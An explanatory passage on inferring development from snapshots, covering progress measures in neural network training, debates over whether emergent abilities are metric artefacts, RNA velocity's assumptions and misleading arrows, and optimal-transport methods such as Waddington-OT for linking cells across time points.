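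Mao and colleagues explain the need for this clock with two runs that follow the same path, one twice as fast as the other. Suppose the slow run's progress increases by 0.1 every 1,000 steps and the fast run's by 0.2. At step 2,000, the slow run is at 0.2 and the fast run is at 0.4, so their predictions differ. Adding up such differences across steps would make the runs seem to learn in different ways. Matching the runs by progress pairs the slow run's step 4,000 with the fast run's step 2,000, where both are at 0.4 and their predictions are identical. The predictions also match at every other value of progress, so the distance between the two paths is zero.

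Across 2,296 training set-ups on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, progress tracked the error rate closely (R² = 0.95 on training images and 0.88 on new ones). A large residual network, a common type of image classifier, followed nearly the same path as a small one but made more progress in the same number of updates, so comparing the two update by update would have mistaken a difference in speed for a difference in path.

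Progress is still a single number, so networks with different predictions can have the same progress. With three images and two labels, the formula takes the median of the three images' separate values. A network at 2/3 on all three images therefore gets the same progress as one at 2/3 on two of them and 0 on the third. Real networks also stay well away from the shortest path, on which they would learn every image at the same rate. Mao and colleagues suggest this is because networks learn easy images first. Some networks classified every training image correctly but had progress below 1 because they were not fully confident.

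The shortest path may be a poorer guide on more complex tasks. In *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation*, Krishnagopal (2026) found that networks' internal representations take less direct paths when a task depends on more complicated combinations of input factors. Predictions lie in a different space, and whether they behave the same way is an open question. Measuring progress also requires a known right answer, but a sentence can often continue in several acceptable ways.

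### One curve on two time axes

Changing the clock's spacing can change how sudden a transition looks. Suppose a model's accuracy after t steps is t/(t + 1,000), in a run of 100,000 steps. The table gives the accuracy at evenly spaced points on a linear axis, and then on a logarithmic axis, where each unit of distance multiplies the number of steps by ten.

| Position on the axis | Start | 1/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 | 4/5 | End |
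|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary axis: step** | 0 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
| **Accuracy** | 0% | 95% | 98% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| **Logarithmic axis: step** | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| **Accuracy** | 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% | 99% |

Accuracy shoots up at the left edge of the ordinary axis and then barely moves, while on the logarithmic axis it climbs gradually. The rise from 10% to 90% takes up 9% of the ordinary axis and 38% of the logarithmic one. The logarithmic axis compresses changes late in training, so a change that lasts from step 50,000 to step 100,000 fills half of the ordinary axis but only 6% of the logarithmic one.

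*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) found that induction heads form between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, a window that covers perhaps 1–2% of training for large models. This window looks narrow on a linear axis, but on a logarithmic axis it is one doubling, as wide as any other. Some findings don't depend on the choice of axis. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text and their loss briefly fell faster. Stretching the axis would move all these changes together, so they would still coincide.

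*Sudden Drops in the Loss* tested whether the choice of clock could explain why one change in BERT looked abrupt. Partway through training, the model's attention heads quickly came to link grammatically related words. The change was still abrupt when plotted against the size of the weights, their distance from their starting values, or the approximate distance they had travelled, which suggests that it didn't look abrupt just because the updates had become larger. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, also report an abrupt change in the words their model produced, plotted against ordinary training steps. This is weak evidence, because they studied only one model, with 3.6 million weights.

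### Are sudden abilities an artefact of the metric?

The choice of metric can also create a jump. The dispute over this began with model size rather than training time. Researchers had called an ability *emergent* if small models lacked it and larger ones had it, and many such abilities seemed to appear abruptly. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the metrics were mainly responsible.

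Suppose an answer has five tokens, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a fully correct answer is p<sup>5</sup>. If p rises evenly from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, this chance rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the expected number of wrong tokens, 5(1 − p), falls evenly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. A small test can make the rise in fully correct answers look more sudden, because a model with 0.1% accuracy will usually get none of a hundred questions right. The same arithmetic applies to checkpoints if p rises during training.

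Schaeffer and colleagues tested this account on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. Accuracy rose sharply, but the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92% of these claims involved two all-or-nothing metrics, one requiring an exact match and the other the right choice from a list. This is strong evidence that metrics produced many of the reported jumps, but it doesn't rule out jumps with other causes.

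The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that several tasks, including modular arithmetic and some translation tasks, show discontinuities even under continuous metrics. It also questions the score that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect emergence, which divides the total change in performance by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes. If four models of increasing size achieve 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% on a task, the emergence score is only 8.5, below the threshold, despite the obvious jump at the end.

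Du and colleagues found that performance on four difficult benchmarks stayed at chance until the training loss fell to about 2.2. When they re-examined two of the benchmarks with continuous metrics, the threshold remained, with scores staying flat until that point and then climbing gradually.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer a different explanation, based on chance. They trained small models on addition from hundreds of random seeds, then tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes the runs formed two groups, one that mostly failed and one that mostly succeeded, and the share of successes generally rose gradually with size. Someone who trains one model of each size may therefore see a jump because the next model lands in the successful group. The runs still split into two groups when scored with a continuous measure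 of error. They also found a similar split in a language model with half a billion weights when they reset its last layers 80 times and retrained it each time.

Differences between seeds cannot explain a jump between checkpoints of one run. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, the change in BERT's attention heads and a later improvement in grammar both remained abrupt under continuous metrics. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) looked for changes that the total loss might hide by splitting each example's loss into contributions from different directions of movement through the weights. For some groups of examples, the total loss changed smoothly but one contribution changed suddenly. In one such group, the model had to predict "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. A sudden change in one contribution is weaker evidence than a jump in the total loss, because choosing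 the directions is also a choice of metric.

Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some sudden abilities but not all. They consider it an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes in a network's internal mechanisms. In one set of controlled experiments, many attention heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour, and their combined effect produced a sharp transition. Even a jump that appears under every clock and metric may therefore occur without a sudden change in any single component.

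## What does RNA velocity measure, and why can its arrows mislead?

Pseudotime needs a root because a table of counts looks the same whichever way the cells are developing. With *RNA velocity*, biologists try to infer the direction from the snapshot itself. La Manno, Soldatov and colleagues (2018), in *RNA velocity of single cells*, used the newly made RNA that standard sequencing also picks up to estimate how each gene's expression was changing at the moment of measurement. Biologists usually display the result as arrows on a two-dimensional map of the cells. The arrows have often pointed the right way, but some steps in the calculation can turn poor velocity estimates into tidy arrows.

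### New RNA and finished RNA

*Introns* are the pieces that a cell cuts out of new RNA during splicing. The DNA strands that capture messenger RNA for sequencing are designed to bind to a run of As at its end, but they also bind to similar runs inside introns, so they capture some unspliced RNA too. In data from four common sequencing methods, La Manno and colleagues found that 15–25% of the sequenced fragments contained unspliced RNA.

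When a gene switches on, its unspliced RNA builds up before its spliced RNA, and when the gene switches off, the unspliced RNA runs out first. RNA velocity uses the same equations as Chronocell, with rates α for production, β for splicing and γ for degradation. A gene's velocity is the rate of change of its spliced RNA, ds/dt = βu − γs, where u is the amount of unspliced RNA and s is the amount of spliced RNA.

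Suppose α = 2 while a gene is on, β = 1 and γ = 0.5, all per hour. If the gene stays on, u settles at 2 and s at 4. Now consider two cells measured when s = 2, one in which the gene recently switched on and one in which it recently switched off. Solving the equations gives u = 1.83 in the first cell and 0.17 in the second, so their velocities are +0.83 and −0.83. A pseudotime program that used only spliced RNA would put these two cells in the same place.

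The velocity is zero when u/s = γ/β. If a cell has more unspliced RNA than this ratio implies, its expression of the gene is rising, and if it has less, expression is falling. An error in either rate can therefore reverse the inferred direction of change. With β = 1, u = 2 and s = 3, the velocity is 2 − 1.5 = +0.5 if γ is 0.5, but 2 − 2.4 = −0.4 if γ is 0.8. An ordinary sequencing experiment does not measure β or γ, so a program has to estimate them from the same cells whose velocities it will calculate. For a neural network, researchers can calculate the gradient exactly from a checkpoint and a batch of data.

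### Two ways to fit the rates

La Manno and colleagues wrote a program called velocyto, which estimates the ratio γ/β from cells it assumes are in equilibrium. For each gene, it plots u against s for all the cells and fits a line through those with the highest and lowest expression. The slope of this line is the estimate, and a cell's velocity for that gene is its height above or below the line. Velocyto can't separate β from γ, so it assumes β is the same for every gene.

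The fit goes wrong if no cell has reached equilibrium. In the example above, two hours after the gene switches on, u is 1.73 and s is 1.60. If the snapshot contains no later cells, the line will pass through this cell and give it a velocity of zero, although its true velocity is +0.93. A single line also may not fit a gene in every tissue. La Manno and colleagues found that 11% of genes had different slopes in different tissues across a collection of mouse tissues.

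A later program, scVelo, does not assume that all genes share a splicing rate or that the data include cells at equilibrium. Its dynamical model, introduced in *Generalizing RNA Velocity to Transient Cell States Through Dynamical Modeling* (2020), fits the whole curve that a gene traces as it switches on and off. For each gene, it estimates all three rates and a time for every cell, alternately adjusting the rates and the times until they fit the counts. Because it fits each gene separately, a cell can be assigned an early time for one gene and a late time for another. The program combines each cell's times only after the fitting, by taking a value near their median.

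Relaxing assumptions did not always improve the results. In *RNA velocity unraveled* (2022), Gorin, Fang and colleagues ran both programs on cells from the developing human forebrain, where stem-like cells called radial glia are known to turn into neurons. Velocyto gave the right direction, but scVelo reversed it.

Both programs also assume that a gene produces RNA at a steady rate while it is on, but mammalian cells make most RNA in bursts. A cell caught just after a burst has extra unspliced RNA even if it is not developing into anything. Both programs also sort RNA into only two classes, spliced and unspliced, although an average human transcript has four to seven introns and may have lost only some of them. When Gorin and colleagues compared programs for counting the two classes, the counts agreed well for spliced RNA but less well for unspliced RNA.

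### When the rates change

Both fits treat β and γ as constant, and this assumption can reverse an arrow even when the counts are accurate. Suppose β = 1 and γ rises from 0.2 to 0.6 as a gene switches on. While γ is still 0.2, a cell with u = 1 and s = 3 has a velocity of 1 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.4. A program that took γ = 0.6 from the fully developed cells would calculate 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −0.8 for the same cell.

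In *RNA velocity*, a review by developers of both programs, Bergen, Soldatov and colleagues (2021) found this effect in simulations. A slow rise in degradation, or a slow fall in splicing, made a gene that was switching on look as if it were switching off. They suspected changing rates in blood-forming cells from umbilical cords, where the plotted arrows ran backwards. In developing red blood cells, the likely cause was a late boost in RNA production. Unspliced and spliced RNA both rose well above earlier levels, and the fitted model misclassified cells that had not yet had the boost as lowering their expression.

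They also studied mature blood cells, which should not have been turning into one another. The program still drew arrows between the cell types, even when it used only three genes, none of which showed any sign of a transition. Bergen and colleagues attributed this to noise. The program draws the arrows from its best estimate of each velocity, without accounting for how uncertain that estimate is.

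### From counts to arrows

Two more steps, one before the fit and one after it, depend on each cell's neighbours. Counts for a single gene in a single cell are often zero or one, so before fitting, the program replaces each count with an average over the cell's neighbours, which are the cells with the most similar spliced RNA. ScVelo uses 30 neighbours by default, while La Manno and colleagues used between 5 and 550, depending on the dataset.

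After the fit, each cell has a velocity for every gene that the model fitted well, often hundreds of them, and the program has to turn these into one arrow on a flat map. Popular methods for drawing such maps, t-SNE and UMAP, aim to keep similar cells together, but they don't supply a simple formula for where a new point would go. The usual solution is to point the arrow at existing cells. If E(s<sub>j</sub>) is the position of cell j on the map, the arrow for cell i is

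V<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>ij</sub> [E(s<sub>j</sub>) − E(s<sub>i</sub>)],

where the sum runs over nearby cells, and the weight w<sub>ij</sub> is larger if going from cell i to cell j means changing expression in roughly the direction of cell i's velocity.

For example, suppose a cell has 5 molecules of each of two genes, and its velocity is +1 for gene 1 and 0 for gene 2. Its neighbours are A at (6, 6) and B at (4, 5). The angle between the velocity and the step to A is 45°, and the angle to B is 180°, so the arrow points mainly towards A, even though the velocity for gene 2 is zero. If we remove A from the data and the next-best neighbour is C at (5, 6), the arrow turns towards C. Making the velocity ten times larger doesn't change the angles or the arrow.

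The program then averages the arrows over small regions of the map, or joins them into flowing lines, because thousands of separate arrows would be unreadable.

### What the arrows reflect

Zheng, Stein-O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Pumping the brakes on RNA velocity by understanding and interpreting RNA velocity*, did the same kind of removal on real cells. In a well-studied dataset from the mouse pancreas, the arrows correctly lead from precursor cells to beta cells, which make insulin. They deleted the beta cells before the plotting step, without changing any of the estimated velocities, and the precursors' arrows then pointed to alpha cells, a different cell type. So if an experiment misses the cell type that the precursors really become, the plot can show a clear flow toward the wrong one.

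To test the plotting step by itself, they simulated 500 cells with little noise and plotted the true velocities. The arrows pointed in the right directions, but their lengths had no meaningful relationship to the cells' true speeds, so a long arrow on such a plot is not evidence of fast development. On a map made by principal component analysis, speed had a correlation of 0.9 with true speed. This method combines genes in fixed proportions, so a program can calculate where a velocity leads even if no cell is there.

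Gorin and colleagues tested how much of the velocity information the plot uses. They kept only the sign of each gene's velocity, which shows whether the gene's expression is rising or falling but not how fast. On the forebrain data, the resulting arrows were about as good as those from the full velocities, so most of the information that the fit is supposed to provide had no visible effect. Reducing the data to two dimensions also changes which cells count as neighbours. By the team's overlap measure, a forebrain cell kept only about 60 to 70 of its 150 original neighbours.

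Averaging over neighbours before the fit mattered even more than the plotting. When Zheng and colleagues made their simulated data five times noisier, the cells formed a round cloud on the map instead of lying along a path. The program still drew a smooth flow across the cloud, but more than half of the individual arrows were badly wrong. The team then repeated the analysis on the same noisy counts, but chose each cell's neighbours using the data from before they added the noise. The arrows improved greatly, mainly because the averaging before the fit was better. Much of the error therefore came from averaging the wrong cells together, and researchers running a real experiment can't know which cells are the right ones to average.

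The estimated γ/β also depends on the number of neighbours. As Gorin and colleagues increased that number on the forebrain data, the estimate kept changing and no value stood out as best. The share of cells in which a gene seemed to be rising was more stable. They concluded that the fit works better as a yes-or-no test of whether a gene is rising than as a measurement of its rate.

These results undermine a common use of RNA velocity, confirming that a map or trajectory is right. The program chooses neighbours from the same spliced counts used to draw the map, so the arrows tend to flow along the map whether or not it is accurate. They also can't show a transition between two groups of cells that lie far apart on it. Smoothness isn't evidence of accuracy either. *Challenges and progress in RNA velocity* (Ancheta, Dorman and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods on one mouse and two zebrafish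 datasets. One of them, UniTVelo, gave the smoothest arrows, but in one zebrafish dataset they ran backwards, from specialised cells to their precursors.

The choice of method also affects which genes seem important. Ancheta and colleagues used each method's velocities to list the 100 genes most closely associated with becoming a beta cell. Only one gene, Pdx1, was on all five lists. Pdx1 is a well-known master regulator of beta cells, so the overlap is meaningful, but a biologist who used a single method would have had little reason to trust most of the other 99 genes. Ancheta and colleagues recommend using RNA velocity to generate hypotheses for experiments.

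### Where the direction has been right

Unspliced RNA can still carry a real signal. La Manno and colleagues tested their method on mouse cells that develop into chromaffin cells, which release adrenaline. The arrows ran from the precursors to the chromaffin cells, and an experiment that marked the precursors and looked for their descendants confirmed this direction. The team estimated that the velocities predicted gene expression 2.5 to 3.8 hours ahead. To predict further, a program has to chain together many short steps through other cells in the snapshot.

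Zheng and colleagues also tested scVelo on dividing cells in which fluorescent proteins reveal the stage of the cell cycle. Its estimates of whether a gene's expression was rising or falling mostly matched what the stage implied. For a typical gene, the older steady-state model gave a different direction from scVelo in 30% of cells, yet the two models produced nearly the same plot. A correct plot is therefore weak evidence that the velocities used to draw it are correct.

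The cell cycle is an unusually favourable case. It was the only major process under way, and its genes both rise and fall, so the data covered the whole curve. In ten datasets the team examined, cell-cycle genes were the only well-fitting genes with the whole curve covered. Most developmental genes only rise or only fall, so the data cover half the curve or less.

### Reporting uncertainty

Some newer methods address the problem that Bergen and colleagues found in mature blood cells, where noisy estimates produced definite arrows. One of them, veloVI, estimates a range of plausible velocities for each cell instead of a single value. If the range includes opposite directions, a biologist can see that the data don't determine which way the cell is developing. But veloVI's range is only reliable if its model of splicing is right. If γ changes during development and the model holds it constant,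 every velocity in the range may point the wrong way.

Zheng and colleagues proposed a check on scVelo's fit. If the cell times it infers are meaningful, they should explain much of the variation in unspliced RNA, which scVelo doesn't use to choose neighbours. In the dataset of mature blood cells, the inferred times explained less than 10% of this variation for a typical gene, the worst result of the ten datasets. The next worst were two datasets from early mouse embryos, where other researchers had already reported backward arrows. The check is therefore a useful warning, but passing it doesn't prove the arrows are right.

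### Timing new RNA directly

*Metabolic labelling* lets researchers measure RNA degradation rates per hour without relying on splicing, which can't provide rates in real time from a single snapshot. They feed living cells a chemically modified building block of RNA for a known time, then sequence the cells. RNA made during that time carries the label, and older RNA doesn't. If a gene's total RNA is steady and cells degrade it at rate γ, the labelled fraction after t hours is 1 − e<sup>−γt</sup>. For example, if half the RNA is labelled after two hours, γ is 0.69/2, or about 0.35 per hour.

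Labelling can therefore test the assumptions behind RNA velocity, and the results so far are mixed. In an experiment by La Manno and colleagues, 83% of genes accumulated new RNA as constant rates would predict. But Bergen and colleagues cite later labelling experiments in which rates varied over the cell cycle and as intestinal stem cells specialised. Zheng and colleagues describe a study in which velocities from labelling and splicing agreed poorly for the three genes compared. They caution that the two methods measure slightly different things, and three genes are too few to settle the question.

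Labelling provides the missing time scale and removes much of the uncertainty about rates. It can't be added to existing datasets, because the cells have to be alive when they receive the label. Plots of the resulting velocities can still mislead if a program averages them over the wrong neighbours or can only point arrows towards cells in the sample.

### Letting genes control one another

The rate of production, α, depends in reality on proteins that other genes encode. *RegVelo*, a program from 2026, includes this dependence. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RegVelo*, replace the constant α for gene g with

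α<sub>g</sub> = h([Ws + b]<sub>g</sub>),

where s lists the spliced RNA of all the genes, b sets each gene's basic rate, and h is a fixed nonlinear function. W is a table of influences, in which a positive entry means that one gene activates another and a negative entry means that it represses it. The user can supply a first draft of W from other experiments, and the program revises it while fitting the velocities. All the genes now belong to one system of equations, so production can speed up or slow down as a cell develops.

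On dividing cells with fluorescent markers, the times RegVelo inferred had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the times from the markers. Its directions were only slightly better than those of the best competing method. It had a clearer advantage on developing human blood, where constant production rates are a poor assumption. It identified all five mature cell types as end points, which neither scVelo nor veloVI did. Results worsened when the team removed the table of influences.

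The most demanding test used the neural crest of zebrafish embryos, cells that give rise to pigment cells, parts of the face and other tissues. Wang and colleagues simulated the loss of a regulatory gene by deleting its influence on other genes, and predicted which cell types would become rarer. They then compared these predictions with embryos in which the genes had been disabled. For eleven genes tested individually, the rank correlation between predicted and observed effects was 0.52 for RegVelo and less than 0.25 for two other programs. RegVelo also predicted that a gene called elf1 promotes pigment cells, and embryos without a working copy of elf1 had fewer pigment cells.

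This is much stronger evidence than a plausible plot, because an experiment could have contradicted the predictions. It is less clear how much RNA velocity contributed to their success. When the team scrambled the first draft of W, RegVelo's score for identifying known regulators in the zebrafish data fell from 0.91 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. That draft came partly from measurements of which stretches of DNA were accessible, and not from splicing.

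RegVelo drops the assumptions that production is constant and that genes act independently, and it reports uncertainty, as veloVI does. But it still holds each gene's β and γ constant, so changing degradation can still cause reversals. It also averages the genes' separate times and starts from counts smoothed over neighbouring cells. To predict a cell's eventual fate, it passes its velocities to another program, CellRank, which moves step by step between cells in the sample and so cannot reach a destination that the experiment failed to capture.

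Gorin and colleagues argued for abandoning the smoothing and fitting the raw counts with a model that treats RNA production as random. Three of the four researchers later used this approach in Chronocell, which gave stable results on only some of their real datasets. Without averaging over neighbouring cells, it is easier to see that the signal in many snapshots is weak.

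## How does optimal transport link cells across time points?

RNA velocity tries to infer the direction of development from a single snapshot. In a time course, the collection dates give the direction, but they don't show which of Monday's cells were like the ancestors of a given Tuesday cell. Many couplings fit the same two marginals. *Identifying the Predictable Drift of a Semimartingale from Marginal Laws* (Mareček, Biffis and colleagues, 2026) points out that choosing one is therefore a modelling assumption. *Optimal transport* assumes that the cells changed as little as possible.

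Optimal transport began in 1781, when Gaspard Monge asked how to move earth for fortifications with the least work. *Optimal-transport analysis of single-cell gene expression sheds light on reprogramming* (Schiebinger, Shu and colleagues, 2019) adapted it to cells with a program called Waddington-OT.

### The cheapest coupling

Let P(x) be the share of earlier cells in state x, Q(y) the share of later cells in state y, and π(x, y) the share that goes from x to y. If c(x, y) is the cost of that move, optimal transport finds the coupling π that minimises

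Σ<sub>x,y</sub> c(x, y) π(x, y), subject to Σ<sub>y</sub> π(x, y) = P(x) and Σ<sub>x</sub> π(x, y) = Q(y).

The two conditions make the rows and columns of the table sum to the observed marginals. The usual cost is the squared distance between x and y. In the first section's example, the number of high cells rose from 40 to 60 out of 100. If the low and high states are 1 unit apart, moving 20 low cells up has a total cost of 20. Moving all 60 low cells up and all 40 high cells down has a total cost of 100, so that coupling is not optimal.

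For each pair of neighbouring time points, Waddington-OT reduces the data to a few combined coordinates (30 in the 2019 study) and measures distance in those instead of across all the genes. Which changes count as small therefore depends on how the analyst prepares the data.

### Cells that cross

Suppose one cell has 0 units of a gene's RNA on Monday and another has 2. By Tuesday the first has risen to 3 and the second has fallen to 1. The squared changes sum to 3² + 1² = 10 for the true pairing, but only 1² + 1² = 2 if 0 is paired with 1 and 2 with 3. Optimal transport minimizes this sum, so it would match the cells as if both had risen by 1 unit.

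Sequencing a million more cells of these two kinds would give the same wrong answer. Sampling more often would not help either if we measure only one gene, because the two cells pass through the same expression level on the way, and from then on we can't tell them apart from the measurements.

Measuring a second gene can correct the pairing. Suppose this gene stays at 0 in the first cell and at h in the second. The wrong pairing now costs 2 + 2h², so optimal transport finds the true pairing if h is greater than 2. If the cells change at a steady rate and we sample every half-day instead of every day, any h greater than 1 is enough. Frequent sampling and informative measurements both make the least-movement assumption safer.

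### Allowing for chance

Plain optimal transport usually sends each earlier cell to one destination, or very few. Real cells in the same state may have different fates, and the later sample can't contain the descendants of a cell that an earlier measurement destroyed. Waddington-OT therefore adds a second term to the cost,

ε Σ<sub>x,y</sub> π(x, y) log π(x, y).

This sum is lowest when the coupling is spread evenly, so a larger ε gives each cell a wider range of possible destinations. Mathematicians call this *entropic* regularisation because the sum is the negative of the coupling's entropy.

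The extra term also makes the problem easier to solve. The best coupling now has the form a(x) e<sup>−c(x, y)/ε</sup> b(y), so the program only has to find one multiplier for each row and one for each column. It does this with *Sinkhorn iterations*: it starts from the weights e<sup>−c/ε</sup>, rescales every row to its correct total, then every column, and repeats until both are right. Here is the calculation for the two crossing cells, with ε = 4 and every row and column adding up to 1:

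| Stage | 0 → 1 | 0 → 3 | 2 → 1 | 2 → 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting weights** | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| **After rescaling rows** | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **After rescaling columns** | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| **After rescaling rows again** | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| **Final coupling** | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

The true pairing now gets 27% of the weight instead of none. But Waddington-OT divides all costs by their median and uses ε = 0.05 by default, and at that setting almost all the weight goes back to the wrong pairing. The spread in the coupling represents uncertainty about where cells went, assuming they moved as little as possible, but not uncertainty about that assumption.

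The size of ε corresponds to how much cells move at random between samples. If cells moved only through random kicks, entropic transport with the right ε would give the correct average coupling, a result that goes back to Erwin Schrödinger's 1932 work. When the cost is half the squared distance, the right value is ε = σ²Δt, where σ is the size of the kicks and Δt is the time between samples.

Developing cells also drift, but drift matters less over short intervals. Zhang, Afanassiev and colleagues (2021) explain in *Optimal transport analysis reveals trajectories in steady-state systems* that drift moves a cell in proportion to the time elapsed, whereas random movement grows only with the square root of that time. In the first section's example of drift and diffusion, cells drifted 8 molecules in four hours, against a random spread of 6. In 36 seconds they would drift only 0.02 molecules,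 against a random spread of 0.3. Pure diffusion is therefore a good approximation over a short enough interval. Whether half a day is short enough depends on how quickly the cells are changing.

### Cells that divide and die

Monge's problem involves moving a fixed amount of earth, but cells multiply. Suppose a dish contains 50 cells of type A and 50 of type B. Every A cell divides once, the B cells neither divide nor die, and no cell changes type. The dish now holds 100 A cells and 50 B cells, so a sample of 100 will contain about 67 A and 33 B. A method that ignores growth can only account for A's rise from 50% to 67% by cells changing type, and the smallest change that fits is 17 of the 50 B cells, a third of them, turning into A.

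Waddington-OT corrects for this by reweighting the earlier cells before it transports them. If cells in state x multiply by a factor g(x) per day, the reweighted distribution is

P̃(x) = P(x) g(x)<sup>Δt</sup> / Σ<sub>z</sub> P(z) g(z)<sup>Δt</sup>.

In the example, A has g = 2 and B has g = 1, so the earlier sample becomes two thirds A and one third B. This matches the later sample, and no cell has to change type.

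In practice the growth rates are uncertain, so the program lets the totals deviate from their targets at a price. This makes the transport *unbalanced*. The full objective is

Σ cπ + ε Σ π log π + λ<sub>1</sub> KL(row totals ‖ P̃) + λ<sub>2</sub> KL(column totals ‖ Q),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions match and grows as they diverge. (The text of the 2019 study describes this objective, but the equation printed in the accepted manuscript reverses the sign of the entropy term and swaps λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub>.) By default λ<sub>2</sub> is 50, which forces the coupling to account for almost every later cell. λ<sub>1</sub> is only 1, so the program can change how many descendants each earlier cell has if doing so makes the transport cheaper. It then uses the new row totals as growth rates and solves the problem again.

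This flexibility also helps with sampling error. Schiebinger and colleagues give the example of a rare cell type that makes up 5% of the population at both times. If it makes up 4% of the first sample and 6% of the second, it will seem to have grown by half. The program can attribute this difference to growth, which is false but better than wrongly inferring that other cells turned into the rare type.

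But the same flexibility can hide real changes of type. If a third of the B cells had turned into A and no cell had divided, the samples would look the same as in the example. The program could then wrongly attribute the change to growth in A, because that requires less transport. Only outside information about growth can distinguish the two cases. For the 2019 study, the team estimated division and death from the activity of genes involved in each, allowing doubling times from about 10 to 55 hours. Such information isn't always available. *Direct specification of lymphatic endothelium from mesenchymal progenitors*, a study of how lymphatic vessels form, started with equal growth rates for all cells because there was no clear evidence about how the rates differed.

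### Ancestors, descendants and fates

If we divide each row of a coupling by its total, we get the probable destinations of each earlier cell's descendants. Doing the same with the columns gives the probable origins of each later cell. In the final coupling in the table, for instance, the cell at 3 has a 73% chance of having come from the cell at 2.

To link cells over longer periods, Waddington-OT multiplies the couplings between neighbouring time points. Suppose a day-1 cell has a 70% chance of leading to state P on day 2 and a 30% chance of leading to state Q. If 90% of P's descendants and 20% of Q's are muscle on day 3, the day-1 cell has a 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69 probability of a muscle fate. Running the calculation backwards from a group of late cells gives the group's *ancestor distribution* at every earlier time. Schiebinger and colleagues advise against computing a coupling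 directly between distant time points, because the least-movement assumption is less plausible over a long interval.

Multiplying couplings assumes that a cell's future depends only on its present state. Suppose equal numbers of type A and type B cells pass through the same expression state on day 2, and each cell returns to its own type on day 3. The chained couplings give every A cell an even chance of becoming B, although none did. The team acknowledges that real cells probably have some memory of their past, because a gene's past activity can change how a cell packs its DNA without leaving a trace in its current RNA.

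### Eighteen days of reprogramming

Schiebinger and colleagues applied the method to mouse fibroblasts, which are connective-tissue cells, as they turned into induced pluripotent stem cells (iPSCs), which can develop into many other cell types. The fibroblasts carried four extra genes that a drug switches on. The team gave the drug for eight days, then grew the cells in either a medium with serum or a serum-free medium called 2i. A first experiment covered 65,781 cells at 10 time points. The main experiment covered 259,155 cells at 39 time points over 18 days, usually 12 hours apart, and the team kept 251,203 of them after quality checks.

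Most of the cells changed into something other than iPSCs. Some cells took on a stromal identity, resembling supporting tissue, while others lost their fibroblast character and entered a more epithelial state. Cells in that state gave rise to iPSCs, to cells resembling those of the placenta and, in serum, to neural-like cells. The stromal and epithelial routes separated gradually. Their ancestor distributions differed by 30% on day 3 and by 60% on day 6, where 100% would mean no overlap. By day 5, the activity of the four added genes explained about 75% of the variation in whether the model predicted a stromal or an epithelial fate for a cell.

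After the team withdrew the drug, the inferred ancestors of iPSCs fell from about 40% of all cells on day 8.5 to about 10% by day 10 in 2i and about 1% by day 11 in serum. The few remaining ancestors then multiplied quickly, and from day 15 onwards iPSC-like cells made up 80–90% of the population in 2i.

As a check, the inferred path to iPSCs reproduced the known order of events in which a silenced X chromosome becomes active again. The team also used the ancestor distributions to choose two molecules for testing. Adding Obox6, a gene-regulating protein, roughly doubled the yield of iPSCs in 2i and increased it more in serum. GDF9, a signalling protein, increased the yield four- to fivefold at the highest dose. These experiments show that the analysis can find useful candidates, but they don't test whether the inferred ancestors were correct. Obox6 is normally active in eggs and early embryos,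 so a simpler search for genes linked to pluripotency might have found it too.

The team also ran other programs on the same data. Monocle 2, which ignores collection times, produced a trajectory in which day-0 cells gave rise to day-18 cells, which then gave rise to day-8 cells. STITCH, which uses collection times but doesn't account for growth, traced most iPSCs back to stromal cells. The team considered this implausible because the stromal cells showed signs of permanent growth arrest and cell death. If the team was right, STITCH mistook fast growth for conversion from another cell type, as in the example of types A and B. The comparison somewhat favours Waddington-OT, because its initial growth estimates came from the same kinds of genes that made the stromal origin seem implausible.

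### Fitting all the times at once

Waddington-OT couples one pair of samples at a time. If Tuesday's sample happens to contain too few cells of some type, the couplings on either side of it have to account for a dip that never happened. Lavenant, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a mathematical theory of trajectory inference*, replaced the separate problems with a single one over all the time points. Their method, Global Waddington-OT, looks for a distribution R over whole paths that minimises

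(1/λ) Σ<sub>i</sub> Δt<sub>i</sub> Fit(R at time t<sub>i</sub>, sample i) + τ H(R | W).

The first part measures how poorly R matches each sample, weighted by the gap between samples. The second part uses the relative entropy H to measure how far R departs from W, which is pure random motion with noise level τ. A larger λ gives individual samples less weight, so samples from neighbouring times can correct an unusual one. The team proved that, for populations without division or death, such a method recovers the true paths as the sampling times become dense, if the noise level is known and the drift always points down some landscape, as in Waddington's picture.

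Global Waddington-OT solves the problem on a fixed set of points in state space. *Trajectory Inference via Mean-field Langevin in Path Space* (Chizat, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) removes this restriction while keeping the same biological assumptions. Its algorithm gives each time point its own cloud of movable points. The observed cells pull on the points, entropic transport ties each cloud to the clouds before and after it, and small random movements keep the points spread out. The algorithm provably approaches the best solution. In simulations, it worked with as few as one cell at each intermediate time, because the neighbouring clouds supplied the missing information about the distribution's shape. This suits experiments that sequence single embryos, where each embryo provides a few cells from its own moment of development.

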